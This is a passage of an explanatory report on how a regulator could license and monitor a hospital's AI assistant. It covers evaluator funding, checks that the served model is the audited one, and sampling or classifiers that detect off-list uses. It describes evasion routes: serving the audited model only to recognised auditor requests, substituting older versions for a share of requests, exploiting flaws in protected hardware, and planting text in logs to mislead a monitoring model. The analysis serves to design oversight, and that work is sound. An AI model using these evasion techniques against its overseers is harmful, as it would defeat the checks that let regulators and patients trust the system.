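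Eastmere and Halden would pay into a compulsory fund but wouldn't choose their evaluator. A fund administrator, governed separately from the rest of the oversight body, would invite IVOs to bid by submitting evaluation plans. It would compare prices only among bids that met its standards for expertise, methods and security. Eastmere could object to an IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The fund would pay for completed stages of work, whatever the result. An IVO would earn nothing extra for finding more faults and couldn't sell Eastmere advice on fixing them. Part of the fund would be set aside for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

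Kalkar and colleagues also considered voluntary funding, but found that it leaves an overseer dependent on its sponsor. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. The trust holds the members' contracts, so Meta can't simply dismiss them, but the Board still needs Meta to keep adding money.

Before testing, the IVO would record the question it was investigating, its methods and the evidence it needed. The oversight body would check that the request was proportionate, and a neutral arbitrator would settle disputes. Developers would have to give evidence to IVOs examining a deployer's system, because deployers often don't have it. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside developer for data about its own algorithm and failed to give state auditors complete and timely information.

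If the IVO never received the evidence, it could report that it could not reach a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refused access without good reason, as financial auditing standards already allow. The difference matters less in licensing than elsewhere, because the regulator could refuse the licence in either case.

Reports would come in several versions. The oversight body would receive the full report on Eastmere's assistant, and Eastmere would receive the same report without Halden's trade secrets. A regulator or court would get the full report when it needed to order corrections. The public would get a statement of what the IVO examined, the overall result and its limitations. The IVO would supply evidence and leave the decision about the licence to the regulator.

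Most of what this requires doesn't exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluation organisations, acknowledge that no established standards exist for certifying evaluators and that many evaluation methods still lack validation. They propose starting with what an oversight body can check now, such as technical expertise and documented procedures, and adding requirements as the methods improve. A health regulator could begin sooner with prescription renewals, because doctors already know how to judge whether a prescription is safe.

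The shortage of auditors will probably take longer to fix. Few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked for the developers, belong to the same social circles or share their ideas about which risks matter. Recusal rules and a waiting period between jobs can address conflicts of interest from stock and salaries, but they do much less about shared assumptions. Even random assignment won't give Halden an auditor with a different perspective if every available auditor learned the work in the same few laboratories.

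## How can anyone check that the deployed system is the one that was assessed?

An evaluation of H-7 covers one snapshot, but Eastmere's patients will depend on whichever version Halden is serving months later. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders can match the model a real company serves to the one that was evaluated. They scored nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock and Replicate, that serve models from several developers.

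Each of the nine model companies could earn up to 37 points for things like stable version names, published changes, and links between safety tests and the version in service. The mean score was 16.4, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. No company gave outsiders a way to trace a response to the evaluation of the version that produced it.

The nine companies publish evaluations, and seven gave quantitative safety results, but most evaluations name a product family instead of a snapshot. For example, customers can call a dated version of GPT-5, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI's report gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without specifying which dated version OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest to solving this problem by stating that it had tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. Customers still have only Anthropic's word that the model answering them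 is that snapshot.

One author did all the scoring. The other then checked whether the cited evidence supported each score, but didn't score the companies independently, so the study can't show how often two raters would agree. Abraham and Bucknall also relied entirely on public documents and ordinary customer access, so a regulator with the power to inspect internal records might be able to trace things that outsiders can't.

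### Changes that leave the weights alone

A product name can outlast many versions of the system behind it. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months, through ten documented releases. The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own service doesn't.

Filters are one of several parts that a company can alter without changing H-7's weights. If somebody at Eastmere added "keep answers short" to the assistant's standing instructions, the assistant might stop mentioning the warning signs that should send a patient to a doctor. A new filter at Halden could block a leaflet on sexual health. Halden could also install a router, a program that decides which model handles each request, and send apparently simple renewals to a cheaper model.

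Laws often require a company to report a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers:

- **Capability trigger.** If a change moves benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly alters what the system refuses to do, or introduces a new dangerous ability, the company must evaluate the system again in full.
- **Drift trigger.** If the system's answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift past a set threshold, the company must update its documentation.
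- **Component trigger.** If the company changes the instructions, filters, routing, tools, data sources or computing budget, it must log and disclose the change within a fixed period, whatever the effect.

The component trigger is the most useful for a licence, because a company knows that it has edited a filter before anyone knows the edit's effect. The other two depend on tests, which Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating or keeping private to make them harder to prepare for. They don't settle where the thresholds should be, and for Eastmere the thresholds would differ by use. A slight change in which patients the assistant refers to a doctor may cause harm, unlike a slight change in the wording of discharge letters.

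All three triggers rely on the company to report its own changes or test results honestly, so the regulator also needs ways to detect unreported changes.

### Fingerprints lodged with the regulator

The easiest method is a cryptographic commitment. Halden runs the file containing H-7's weights through a standard hash function, which produces a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Changing even one number in the file would produce a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same fingerprint. Halden gives the fingerprint to the regulator, which never needs to see the weights. An inspector can later compute the fingerprint of the file on Halden's servers and compare the two.

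A match proves that the two files are identical. Computing a fingerprint takes little computing power, and the regulator has to store only a line of text for each file. The auditor should compute the original fingerprint from the copy it tested, since Halden could otherwise submit the fingerprint of a different version. The regulator also needs fingerprints of the instructions, filters, routing rules, tool settings and drug database. An outsider could work out the contents of a short settings file by fingerprinting likely settings until one matched, so Halden should add random characters to the file before computing its fingerprint.

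This method assumes that the inspector is looking at the file in service. Halden could show the inspector a server holding the right file while answering Eastmere's requests from another server. Remote customers have the same problem. Replicate labels each deployment with a fingerprint of its contents and keeps old versions available, which Abraham and Bucknall consider the strongest link they found. They conclude that an evaluator could use the label to confirm that the deployed version is the one it tested. But customers can't compute the label from the file themselves, so they have to trust the one Replicate reports.

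A fingerprint also can't show whether a change matters. Companies often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with less precision to save memory. This changes the fingerprint as completely as replacing the model would, even if the model's answers barely change.

### Comparing the live service with a reference copy

An auditor can test the system's answers instead of relying on the files. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to a service and to a reference copy of the model it claimed to run. Language models choose words partly at random, so even two identical copies can give different answers. They therefore tested whether the service's answers differed from the reference answers more than the reference answers differed from each other.

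With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised or watermarked models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at detecting a mild loss of precision, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, spending less than $1 on each service. Eleven gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had released. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because a host could cause one by mishandling a setting.

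Catching a company that replaces the model for only some requests is harder. Honest hosts also choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed for both problems. The auditor first measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, then finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch to account for most of the differences caused by honest settings. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that are still very surprising and compares the count with a threshold set using the genuine model under many legitimate settings.

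The researchers tried this on 26 honest services and on simulated cheats that sent 10% of requests to another model. Each audit used 200 requests, cost less than $0.16 in fees, and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor (GPU). The test wrongly flagged any given honest service at most 6.9% of the time, and it caught at least 69% of cheats in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test caught none in the two main settings where the researchers compared the two tests.

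*API-TAIL*'s test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. It caught none of the cheats at 10% substitution and only 7% at 25%. This result matters most for licensing because Halden might well keep an older version of H-7 running, and a test of this kind could miss its use as a substitute.

Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If a service running the assessed system had a 6.9% chance of failing each monthly test, and the results were independent, it would have about a 58% chance of failing at least once in a year. The regulator should therefore respond to a failed test with a second test and an inspection before it considers suspending the licence.

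The auditor must also decide what counts as a difference. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) compares several ways of scoring answers. Some mainly tested which model was answering, while another was sensitive enough to flag a change of temperature alone in every session. Eastmere's licence covers the instructions and settings as well as the model, so the regulator would want a sensitive test and a log of approved changes that could explain an alarm.

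Gao and colleagues' test and the one in *API-TAIL* both need a trustworthy reference copy of the model. If the model is open-weight, the auditor can download one. H-7 is closed, so Halden would have to let the auditor run the assessed copy in a secure room. The auditor could also collect a few thousand answers during the original assessment and compare the live service with them later. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes how to detect changes this way without the weights. The first answers must come from the assessed snapshot, or the comparison will show only that the service hasn't changed since some unknown starting point.

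Halden could defeat any of these tests by recognising the auditor's requests and using H-7 only for those, so the auditor should send realistic requests through ordinary staff accounts. Contracts can also restrict testing. Six of the nine companies covered by Abraham and Bucknall have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, so Halden's undertaking to admit auditors should expressly allow these tests.

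An auditor with access to the weights can also rerun individual requests. Under *TOPLOC*, the provider keeps a compact record of the model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (words or parts of words). The auditor repeats the calculations and compares the result with the record. In the developers' tests, this detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. An auditor working inside Halden could use this method, but Eastmere couldn't, because it doesn't have H-7's weights.

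### Running the audit and the service in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that even the owner of the computer isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. It can also sign an attestation of the code it is running, using a key built into the chip. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used these two features to link an audit to each later answer. For H-7, their procedure would work as follows:

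1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the test questions.
2. A fresh environment starts up, creates an encryption key and issues an attestation covering its code and that key. Halden and the auditor each check the attestation.
3. Halden encrypts H-7 and sends it in, and the auditor does the same with the tests. Neither can see what the other has sent.
4. The environment runs the tests and releases a single overall result. It also publishes an attestation containing the result and the fingerprints of the model and the tests.
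5. To serve users, Halden loads H-7 into another environment, which compares the model's fingerprint with the published one and stops if they differ.
6. Eastmere sends an encrypted request. With each answer it receives an attestation that links the request, the answer, the model and the audit result.

If the hardware works as intended, the last attestation proves that the audited model produced that particular answer, but not that the answer is right or that the tests were good. An attestation covers only what is inside the environment, so the instructions and filters must be in there too. If Eastmere's own software edited the answer afterwards, the pharmacy would notice only by comparing it with the signed version.

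Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a small Llama model that had 8 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts on each of three benchmarks. Their results show what the protection cost:

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Protected environment on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of processor cores, unprotected | $2.61 | 2.04 |
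| GPU, unprotected, with the model at higher precision | $0.12 | 202 |

The protection made the service about 2.2 times as expensive. The protected prototype cost about 48 times as much as a GPU, mostly because it ran on an ordinary processor. The paper's overhead figure of 21.7 times compares the unprotected processor with the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version built on GPUs with their own protected mode to cost perhaps five times as much as normal service, but they hadn't built one. They also noted that the available technology couldn't protect a model spread over several GPUs, as the largest models are.

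An optional first step in Schnabl and colleagues' design would weaken a licence. A developer can quantise its model inside a protected environment, have the small version audited, and then serve the full version, with an attestation that one came from the other. In their tests, the quantised model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the more precise one, yet they treat the audit of the small model as a valid approximation. A system that renews prescriptions shouldn't rely on an audit of a model that behaves differently, so the regulator should require Halden to serve the version the auditor tested.

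### Proving each answer mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof can link an answer to a model without any special hardware. Halden would first publish a commitment to H-7's weights. With each answer, it would supply a proof that running those weights on Eastmere's request produces that answer. Anyone could check the proof, which would reveal nothing about the weights.

To make such a proof, the provider turns every step of the model's calculation into equations between whole numbers and commits to all the intermediate values. A checker then tests the equations in combinations the provider couldn't have predicted. If any step is false, the proof will almost certainly fail. The guarantee depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and on the software having no serious bugs.

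The largest model in any test of provable inference so far is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. The test used FlashProve, a system that Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released in November 2026. On a single H100, a GPU that costs tens of thousands of dollars, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. The provider must first spend 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests.

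FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times the GPU time that vLLM, a common program for running models, needs to process the same text. An earlier system, VerInf, needed far more, taking 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). If each of Eastmere's 2 million monthly requests were 1,024 tokens long and H-7 were similar to Maverick, about seven H100s running all month could prove every request.

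The harder problem is that FlashProve proves the output of a slightly different model from the one providers ordinarily run. Ordinary models use floating-point numbers, which computers round as they go, so the result can depend on the order of the calculations. A proof needs an exact answer, so FlashProve uses a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that Anthropic generated 192 replies with the ordinary model, and none matched the whole-number version's choices at every position. An honest provider running the ordinary model would therefore often be unable to prove its own answers.

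FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens, while a patient's record can be many thousands long. By default, each proof covers only one token of the reply. An optional mode checks every token, but to a looser standard. Ticong adds that Anthropic describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artefact and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial Claude services.

Other systems remove some of these limits but add different ones. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved all 4,096 tokens of a sequence from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. It can also handle 16,384 tokens, and it covers the random sampling used to pick each token. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so it suits only open-weight models. It also relies on a whole-number version of the model, which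 matched the original's most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions.

Halden could resolve the mismatch by serving the whole-number version of H-7 and having the auditor assess that version. Solberg's software can serve such a model at a reasonable speed, but Halden would lose some accuracy and have to rebuild part of its service.

*FlashProve-Next*, a paper by an independent researcher (Song, 2026), describes another method, which leaves the ordinary service unchanged. The provider records its calculations while answering, then proves that a random sample of them is correct to within normal rounding error. The provider also commits to the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing words, so the method could catch some changes that leave the weights alone. But under the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong on every response and still pass.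 Lowering that limit to 10% would take about 6.6 times as much work. One proof took 450 seconds of GPU time with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters.

### A combination for Eastmere

The regulator can cover most of the risk to Eastmere with three methods. The auditor would take fingerprints of every component during the assessment, and inspectors would compare them with the files in service on unannounced visits. The auditor would also collect reference answers and test the live service every month through ordinary staff accounts. For prescription renewals, Halden would run H-7 in a protected environment, and Eastmere's pharmacy system would reject any renewal without a valid attestation. Each method catches some changes that another would miss:

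| What goes wrong | Fingerprints | Monthly tests | Attested renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden replaces H-7 for every request | Caught at the next visit | Probably caught within a month or two | Caught at the first renewal |
| Halden sends a tenth of requests to an older version | Caught if inspectors find the router | Easily missed | Caught for renewals |
| Somebody edits the standing instructions | Caught at the next visit | Caught if the test answers change | Caught if the instructions are inside the environment |
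| Halden shows inspectors the wrong server | Missed | May be caught | Caught for renewals |
| Somebody defeats the hardware protection | Still works | Still works | May be missed |

Attestation is worth its cost for renewals because the assistant will eventually send most of them to the pharmacy before a doctor has seen them. Fingerprints and monthly tests are enough for discharge letters and leaflets, because a doctor reads every letter and a translator checks every leaflet. If renewals made up 5% of Eastmere's requests and every request cost the same to run without protection, making renewals five times as expensive would raise Eastmere's total computing bill by about 20%.

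Halden's duty to give notice of changes should cover every component, including a filter or router that Eastmere can't see. After each notice, the regulator would have the auditor rerun a fixed set of cases, and Eastmere would apply for a new licence if the answers shifted too far. These checks concern only which system is running. Checking whether staff keep to the approved uses depends on the usage logs.

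The regulator shouldn't require zero-knowledge proofs yet, because the FlashProve prototype can't handle requests as long as Eastmere's and covers a version of the model that Halden doesn't serve. Once those limits are removed, the regulator could ask for proofs for a random sample of requests. It should pick the sample only after the answers are recorded, so that Halden can't use H-7 only for the requests it will have to prove. With 3,000 proofs, the regulator would have about a 95% chance of catching a substitution that affected one request in a thousand.

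### What if the hardware can't be trusted?

The main unsolved weakness in this combination is the protected hardware. An attestation is only as reliable as the chip maker's signing keys and firmware and the chip's physical design. Song objects that attestation moves trust from the AI company to the chip maker and ties the method to particular processors. Security researchers have also found flaws in several kinds of protected hardware. The risk is greater here than in most uses of the technology because Halden, the company under inspection, may control the building that houses the machines.

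Makers can fix many flaws with updates, and because an attestation identifies the software on the chip, Eastmere's pharmacy could reject attestations from machines that hadn't installed the updates. But if a researcher revealed a serious flaw in June, nobody could be sure that the attestations from May were genuine, even after an update. Halden should therefore keep enough information about each renewal for an auditor to rerun a sample on other machines.

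Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a result harder to fake, but it puts Halden's secrets at greater risk, because a flaw in any of the chips could expose the model. Moving the machines to a neutral data centre would keep Halden's staff away from them, but Halden and the regulator would have to trust its operator.

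The licence should also specify what happens when someone finds a serious flaw. The safest rule is for Eastmere's doctors to go back to approving every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, until the maker has fixed the flaw and the auditor has rechecked the system.

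## How can anyone check that uses stay on the list?

Eastmere could run exactly the system the auditor tested and still break its licence if a nurse asks the discharge-letter assistant what is causing a patient's chest pain. To catch this, an inspector needs evidence of how people use the system. Several kinds of evidence exist, but most cover only declared deployments.

### Where the evidence comes from

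The simplest tool is a register of deployments, where each entry names the operator, the sites, the snapshot and the approved uses. An operator can still leave a deployment out, but the register makes the omission easy to prove once somebody finds the deployment.

If Halden checks customers' identities before opening accounts, it can give the regulator a list of its health care customers, and the regulator can look for any without a licence. But a hospital that bought its service from an unauthorised reseller wouldn't appear on the list. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to analyse conversations with Claude in bulk, and reports that the tool exposed several accounts reselling access without permission.

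Halden could also issue a separate access key for each approved use, a code that software sends with every request to prove it may use the service. Eastmere's leaflet key would work only in the translation tool, and its renewal key only from the patient website and the pharmacy system. A burst of leaflet requests from the emergency department at 3 am would then stand out. But the key identifies only the use that Eastmere declared. If a nurse pastes a patient's symptoms into the translation tool, the request still carries the leaflet key.

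An inspector who reads the usage logs can catch that nurse, but can't see what people do with the answers. A manager could use accurate discharge summaries to decide which patients to send home early, and the log would contain nothing unusual. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio has similar limits, since it can't establish a user's intentions or what happens after a conversation ends. An inspector on site can watch a shift, compare the log with patients' files, and ask junior staff in private what they use the assistant for.

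Complaints cost the regulator little to collect, but patients rarely know which software handled their case. Experience at Pinterest suggests that complaints are a poor measure of how often people break rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes daily estimates of the share of the site's views that went to forbidden content. These estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed reports from users. Whistleblower reports are rarer than complaints but can be more useful, because an employee may know about a deployment missing from the regulator's records.

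### Classifying conversations that nobody reads

Nobody can read 2 million requests a month, and patients wouldn't want an inspector to read them. Developers already use AI models to sort conversations by purpose without showing them to staff. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the method and its accuracy.

Researchers drew about 1.1 million conversations at random from ChatGPT's consumer plans and took one message from each. After software removed personal details, a small model classified each message into fixed categories, such as related or unrelated to paid work, using up to ten earlier messages for context. The researchers saw only the labels. By June 2025, the model was classifying 73% of messages as unrelated to work.

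To check the labels, staff classified 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Chatterji and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On whether a message was related to work, kappa was 0.83 between the model and the label most staff chose, and 0.66 between pairs of staff. On the message's topic, the corresponding values were 0.56 and 0.47.

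A regulator can expect better results from a narrow question, such as whether a request asked for anything except the translation of an approved leaflet. It should also write down how to classify borderline cases, since people disagree about them too. But 149 messages are far too few to test a classifier on rare breaches. If 0.1% of messages were off-list, a set that size would have a 14% chance of including at least one. The study also left out business, enterprise and education plans, so it covered few of the deployments that would need a licence.

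Clio groups similar conversations instead of sorting them into a fixed list of categories, so it can reveal a use that nobody thought to ask about. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 invented chats, and it reconstructed the chats' categories with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To protect privacy, Clio leaves out personal details, drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model screen the remaining descriptions.

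These protections get in the way of a licence check. If ten nurses at one clinic misused an assistant, Clio might discard them as too small a group. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding a single extreme case. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* promises that the analysis never examines a specific customer's behaviour, which an inspector has to do. A regulator would need something closer to the version Anthropic uses for safety investigations, which removes the limits on group size and lets a few authorised staff link results to accounts.

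Outside researchers have already used their own questions to study private logs. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, in which Claude answered the researchers' questions about roughly 250,000 conversations per study. The researchers received only grouped results. They tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, and nobody could read the conversations to find out why. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that staff discarded all the results from one Oxford question because they suspected it was badly worded. It also warns that a model told to find a problem in every conversation will find one. A question about Eastmere's logs should therefore allow the answers "permitted"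 and "can't tell".

The pilot excluded business customers, and Anthropic found it slow and expensive to run. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the published results and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) doubt that this proves users' privacy is protected. Their tests on a local copy of Clio, using invented patients, showed that layered protections can still leak medical details. An inspector who needs only a number should ask for only a number, because written descriptions are more likely to reveal personal details.

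### Sampling Eastmere's requests

Suppose 0.1% of Eastmere's 2 million monthly requests are off-list, which makes 2,000. An inspector picks *n* requests at random, and reviewers judge every one correctly. If *p* is the share that are off-list, the chance that all *n* are permitted is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this is about 95%. Cankaya uses the same formula for checking computing work in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, and points out that the sample needn't grow with the total. A sample of 3,000 would work equally well for 2 billion requests. At two minutes each, the reviews would take 100 hours.

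The sample is much better for detecting breaches than for counting them. It would contain three breaches on average, but finding exactly three would be consistent with anything from about 400 to 5,800 off-list requests a month. The sample would also almost certainly miss a very rare and dangerous use, such as five requests a month to change an insulin dose. Reviewers' mistakes would lower the detection rate too. If they recognised only half the breaches they saw, the chance of finding at least one of the 2,000 would fall from 95% to 78%.

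An automatic classifier can check every request. Suppose it catches 95% of off-list requests and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones:

| | Off-list | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,900 | 19,980 | 21,880 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 1,978,020 | 1,978,120 |

Under 9% of the flags are right, so an inspector who treated every flag as a breach would usually accuse innocent staff. Reducing false flags matters more here than catching the last few breaches. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of items break a rule, even a 0.1% false-flag rate makes about half of all flags wrong.

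The flags also exaggerate the total, because the classifier flags 1.094% of requests when only 0.1% are off-list. A standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, adjusts for this. Let *q* be the share of requests flagged, *r* the share of off-list requests caught, *f* the share of permitted requests wrongly flagged, and *θ* the true off-list rate. The flags consist of true and false ones, so

*q* = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

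and rearranging gives

*θ* = (*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*) = (0.01094 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001

This gives the right answer only because the example assumes that *f* is exactly 1%. If Eastmere had tested the classifier on 10,000 permitted requests and found 100 false flags, the true value of *f* could easily be anywhere from 0.8% to 1.2%. The formula gives about 6,200 off-list requests at 0.8% and a negative number at 1.2%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a model to search police crash reports, describes the same problem. When only about one case in a thousand is real, a corrected count is meaningless unless the classifier almost never raises a false alarm.

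The correction also fails if the classifier misses too much. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it becomes unstable when *r* is only slightly larger than *f*. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model that checked the work of AI agents in live service recognised only about a fifth of the error patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, which left no figure to correct. A hospital may therefore report no flags because its classifier is poor.

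Having people review a random sample of the flags is more reliable. If they checked 1,500 of the 21,880, they would confirm about 130, and the inspector could estimate that the flagged requests included between 1,600 and 2,200 real breaches. That is far more precise than the estimate from 3,000 requests drawn from the whole pool. The remaining 1,500 reviews should go to unflagged requests. Reviewers would probably find no breaches there, but the classifier could still have missed up to about 4,000. The inspector should therefore also send the classifier off-list requests written by clinicians, to measure how many it catches.

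Pinterest's system combines these steps. It gives every item some chance of selection and riskier items a higher one. To avoid distorting the estimate, it weights each selected item in inverse proportion to its chance, so an item ten times as likely to be picked counts for a tenth as much. It selects items for testing the classifier the same way, since a hand-picked test set can give the wrong error rates. Dobi and colleagues say the system has run daily for more than a year. A health regulator could copy the method, although forbidden images are probably easier for a model to recognise than a discharge summary that strays into diagnosis.

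Sampling by customer helps when a few customers commit most of the breaches. Suppose an inspector is checking 200 clinics that together send 2 million requests a month, and one small clinic sends 1,000, half of them off-list. A random sample of 3,000 from all the requests has only a 53% chance of including any of that clinic's breaches. If the inspector instead takes 15 requests from each clinic, also 3,000 in total, the sample is almost certain to include at least one of them. To estimate the overall breach rate, the inspector has to weight each clinic's result by its number of requests.

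The margin of error should also account for the clustering, because 500 breaches produced by one clinic's faulty template aren't 500 independent pieces of evidence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to do this for comparisons of reviews of scientific papers. The researchers redrew whole papers at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the corrected rate each time. The middle 95% of the results gave the margin of error. If an inspector redrew the 200 clinics this way, about 37% of the redraws would leave out the offending clinic and contain no breaches. The margin would therefore extend to zero, and the inspector would see that the estimate depended on a single clinic.

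### An auditor in a box

Eastmere may not want an inspector to read its patients' requests, and the inspector may not trust Eastmere to run the classifier. In July 2026 researchers released an open-source prototype for this kind of standoff, called an "auditor in a box". It runs an open-weight model inside a trusted execution environment, the protected hardware that Halden would use for renewals. For Eastmere, it would work like this:

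1. Eastmere and the regulator agree on a plan, which fixes the question, the model, any code and the form of the answer. Both sign it.
2. Each side checks the hardware's attestation to confirm that it is running the agreed software.
3. Eastmere encrypts its logs and sends them in.
4. The model reads the logs and answers the question for each request, and ordinary code adds up the results.
5. Both sides receive the agreed answer, such as "14 off-list requests", and nothing else leaves.

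The prototype has run example plans on real protected hardware. In one, a user uploads some chats, and an AI company may ask only what percentage are about work. A party that disputes a flag can appeal by supplying more context or proposing a follow-up question, which the model considers inside the protected hardware. A public ledger records every appeal, so it would show repeated appeals if a company kept rewording its evidence until the flag disappeared.

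The plan can limit each answer to yes or no, which makes it hard for patients' details to leak. A long series of narrow questions could still reveal a lot about one patient, so the plan should also cap how many questions the regulator may ask.

This is still a demonstration. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and nobody with a real interest in cheating has tested it. The model also makes mistakes, and at a 1% rate, false flags would far outnumber real breaches here too. Text in the logs could mislead the model, and because the model is open, a dishonest operator could practise misleading a private copy. The designers suggest choosing at random among several models to make this harder. The box also depends on hardware that may have flaws, and it can process only the logs that Eastmere supplies. If Eastmere left out a ward, a correct answer about the remaining wards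 would be wrong for the hospital as a whole.

### Contracts that promise to keep nothing

Some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the developer deletes each request soon after answering it. Tamkin and colleagues note that Anthropic excludes some of these customers even from its safety investigations. If Eastmere had such a contract, Halden would have no old requests for an inspector to sample. Halden could still screen each request on arrival, but it couldn't look for a pattern over several weeks, such as a doctor obtaining a forbidden diagnosis through a series of harmless-looking questions.

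As a compromise, the designers of the auditor in a box propose that Halden keep the logs encrypted, with the key stored only inside the protected hardware, so that nobody could open them without a plan both sides had signed. This is much more private than ordinary storage, but a hardware flaw could still expose the data. Halden would also be keeping data it had promised to delete, so it would need each customer's agreement to change the contract.

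Eastmere's draft licence allows a simpler solution, because it requires the hospital to keep the logs for three years. Halden could then delete the requests and keep only a count and a digital fingerprint of each one. An inspector could compare these with Eastmere's log to see whether anyone had removed or altered an entry. As with the settings files, Eastmere should add random characters to each request before Halden fingerprints it, and keep a copy of those characters. The contract would still have to let Halden keep the fingerprints. If an applicant insists that neither company keep any logs, the regulator should refuse to license uses that it can check only with logs.

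### Finding deployments that nobody declared

Checking that the records cover every use of the model is still the hardest part. Even perfect logs from Eastmere would not show an unlicensed clinic renewing prescriptions with H-7, or Halden using the model to screen its own job applicants.

The regulator can compare records that different people keep for different reasons. Halden wants payment for every request and Eastmere doesn't want to overpay, so both have reason to keep the bills accurate. If Halden bills Eastmere for 2.3 million requests and Eastmere's log contains 2 million, the hospital has to explain the other 300,000. Some could be automatic retries or staff training, but some could come from a department that never joined the register. The regulator could also search Halden's invoices for clinics that have no licence.

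Billing records miss customers who buy through a reseller, unless the reseller shares its records too. They also miss free accounts and hospitals that run an open-weight model on their own machines. Halden probably doesn't bill itself when its own staff use H-7, so the records would miss that use as well.

Computing records can cover internal use. An inspector would add up the GPU time that Halden needed for its declared services, training and research, then compare the total with the time its chips were busy. A large secret training run would leave an obvious gap, but serving an undeclared hospital would not. The FlashProve tests imply that one H100, running ordinary software, could read 2 million requests of 1,024 tokens in about 55 to 72 hours. Writing the answers would take longer. Even if the whole job took 720 hours, it would use 0.1% of a month's capacity at a data centre with 1,000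 such chips, and normal variation in the workload would hide it.

Companies already keep invoices and computing records, so a regulator could start comparing them without new technology. It would need access to both, and staff who can tell an accounting error from a hidden service.

### Recording what a data centre does

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more ambitious check in 2026. Devices called network taps would copy all the data passing between groups of AI chips and the outside world and turn the copies into fingerprints. The regulator would receive only the fingerprints, and the company would keep the original data on its premises.

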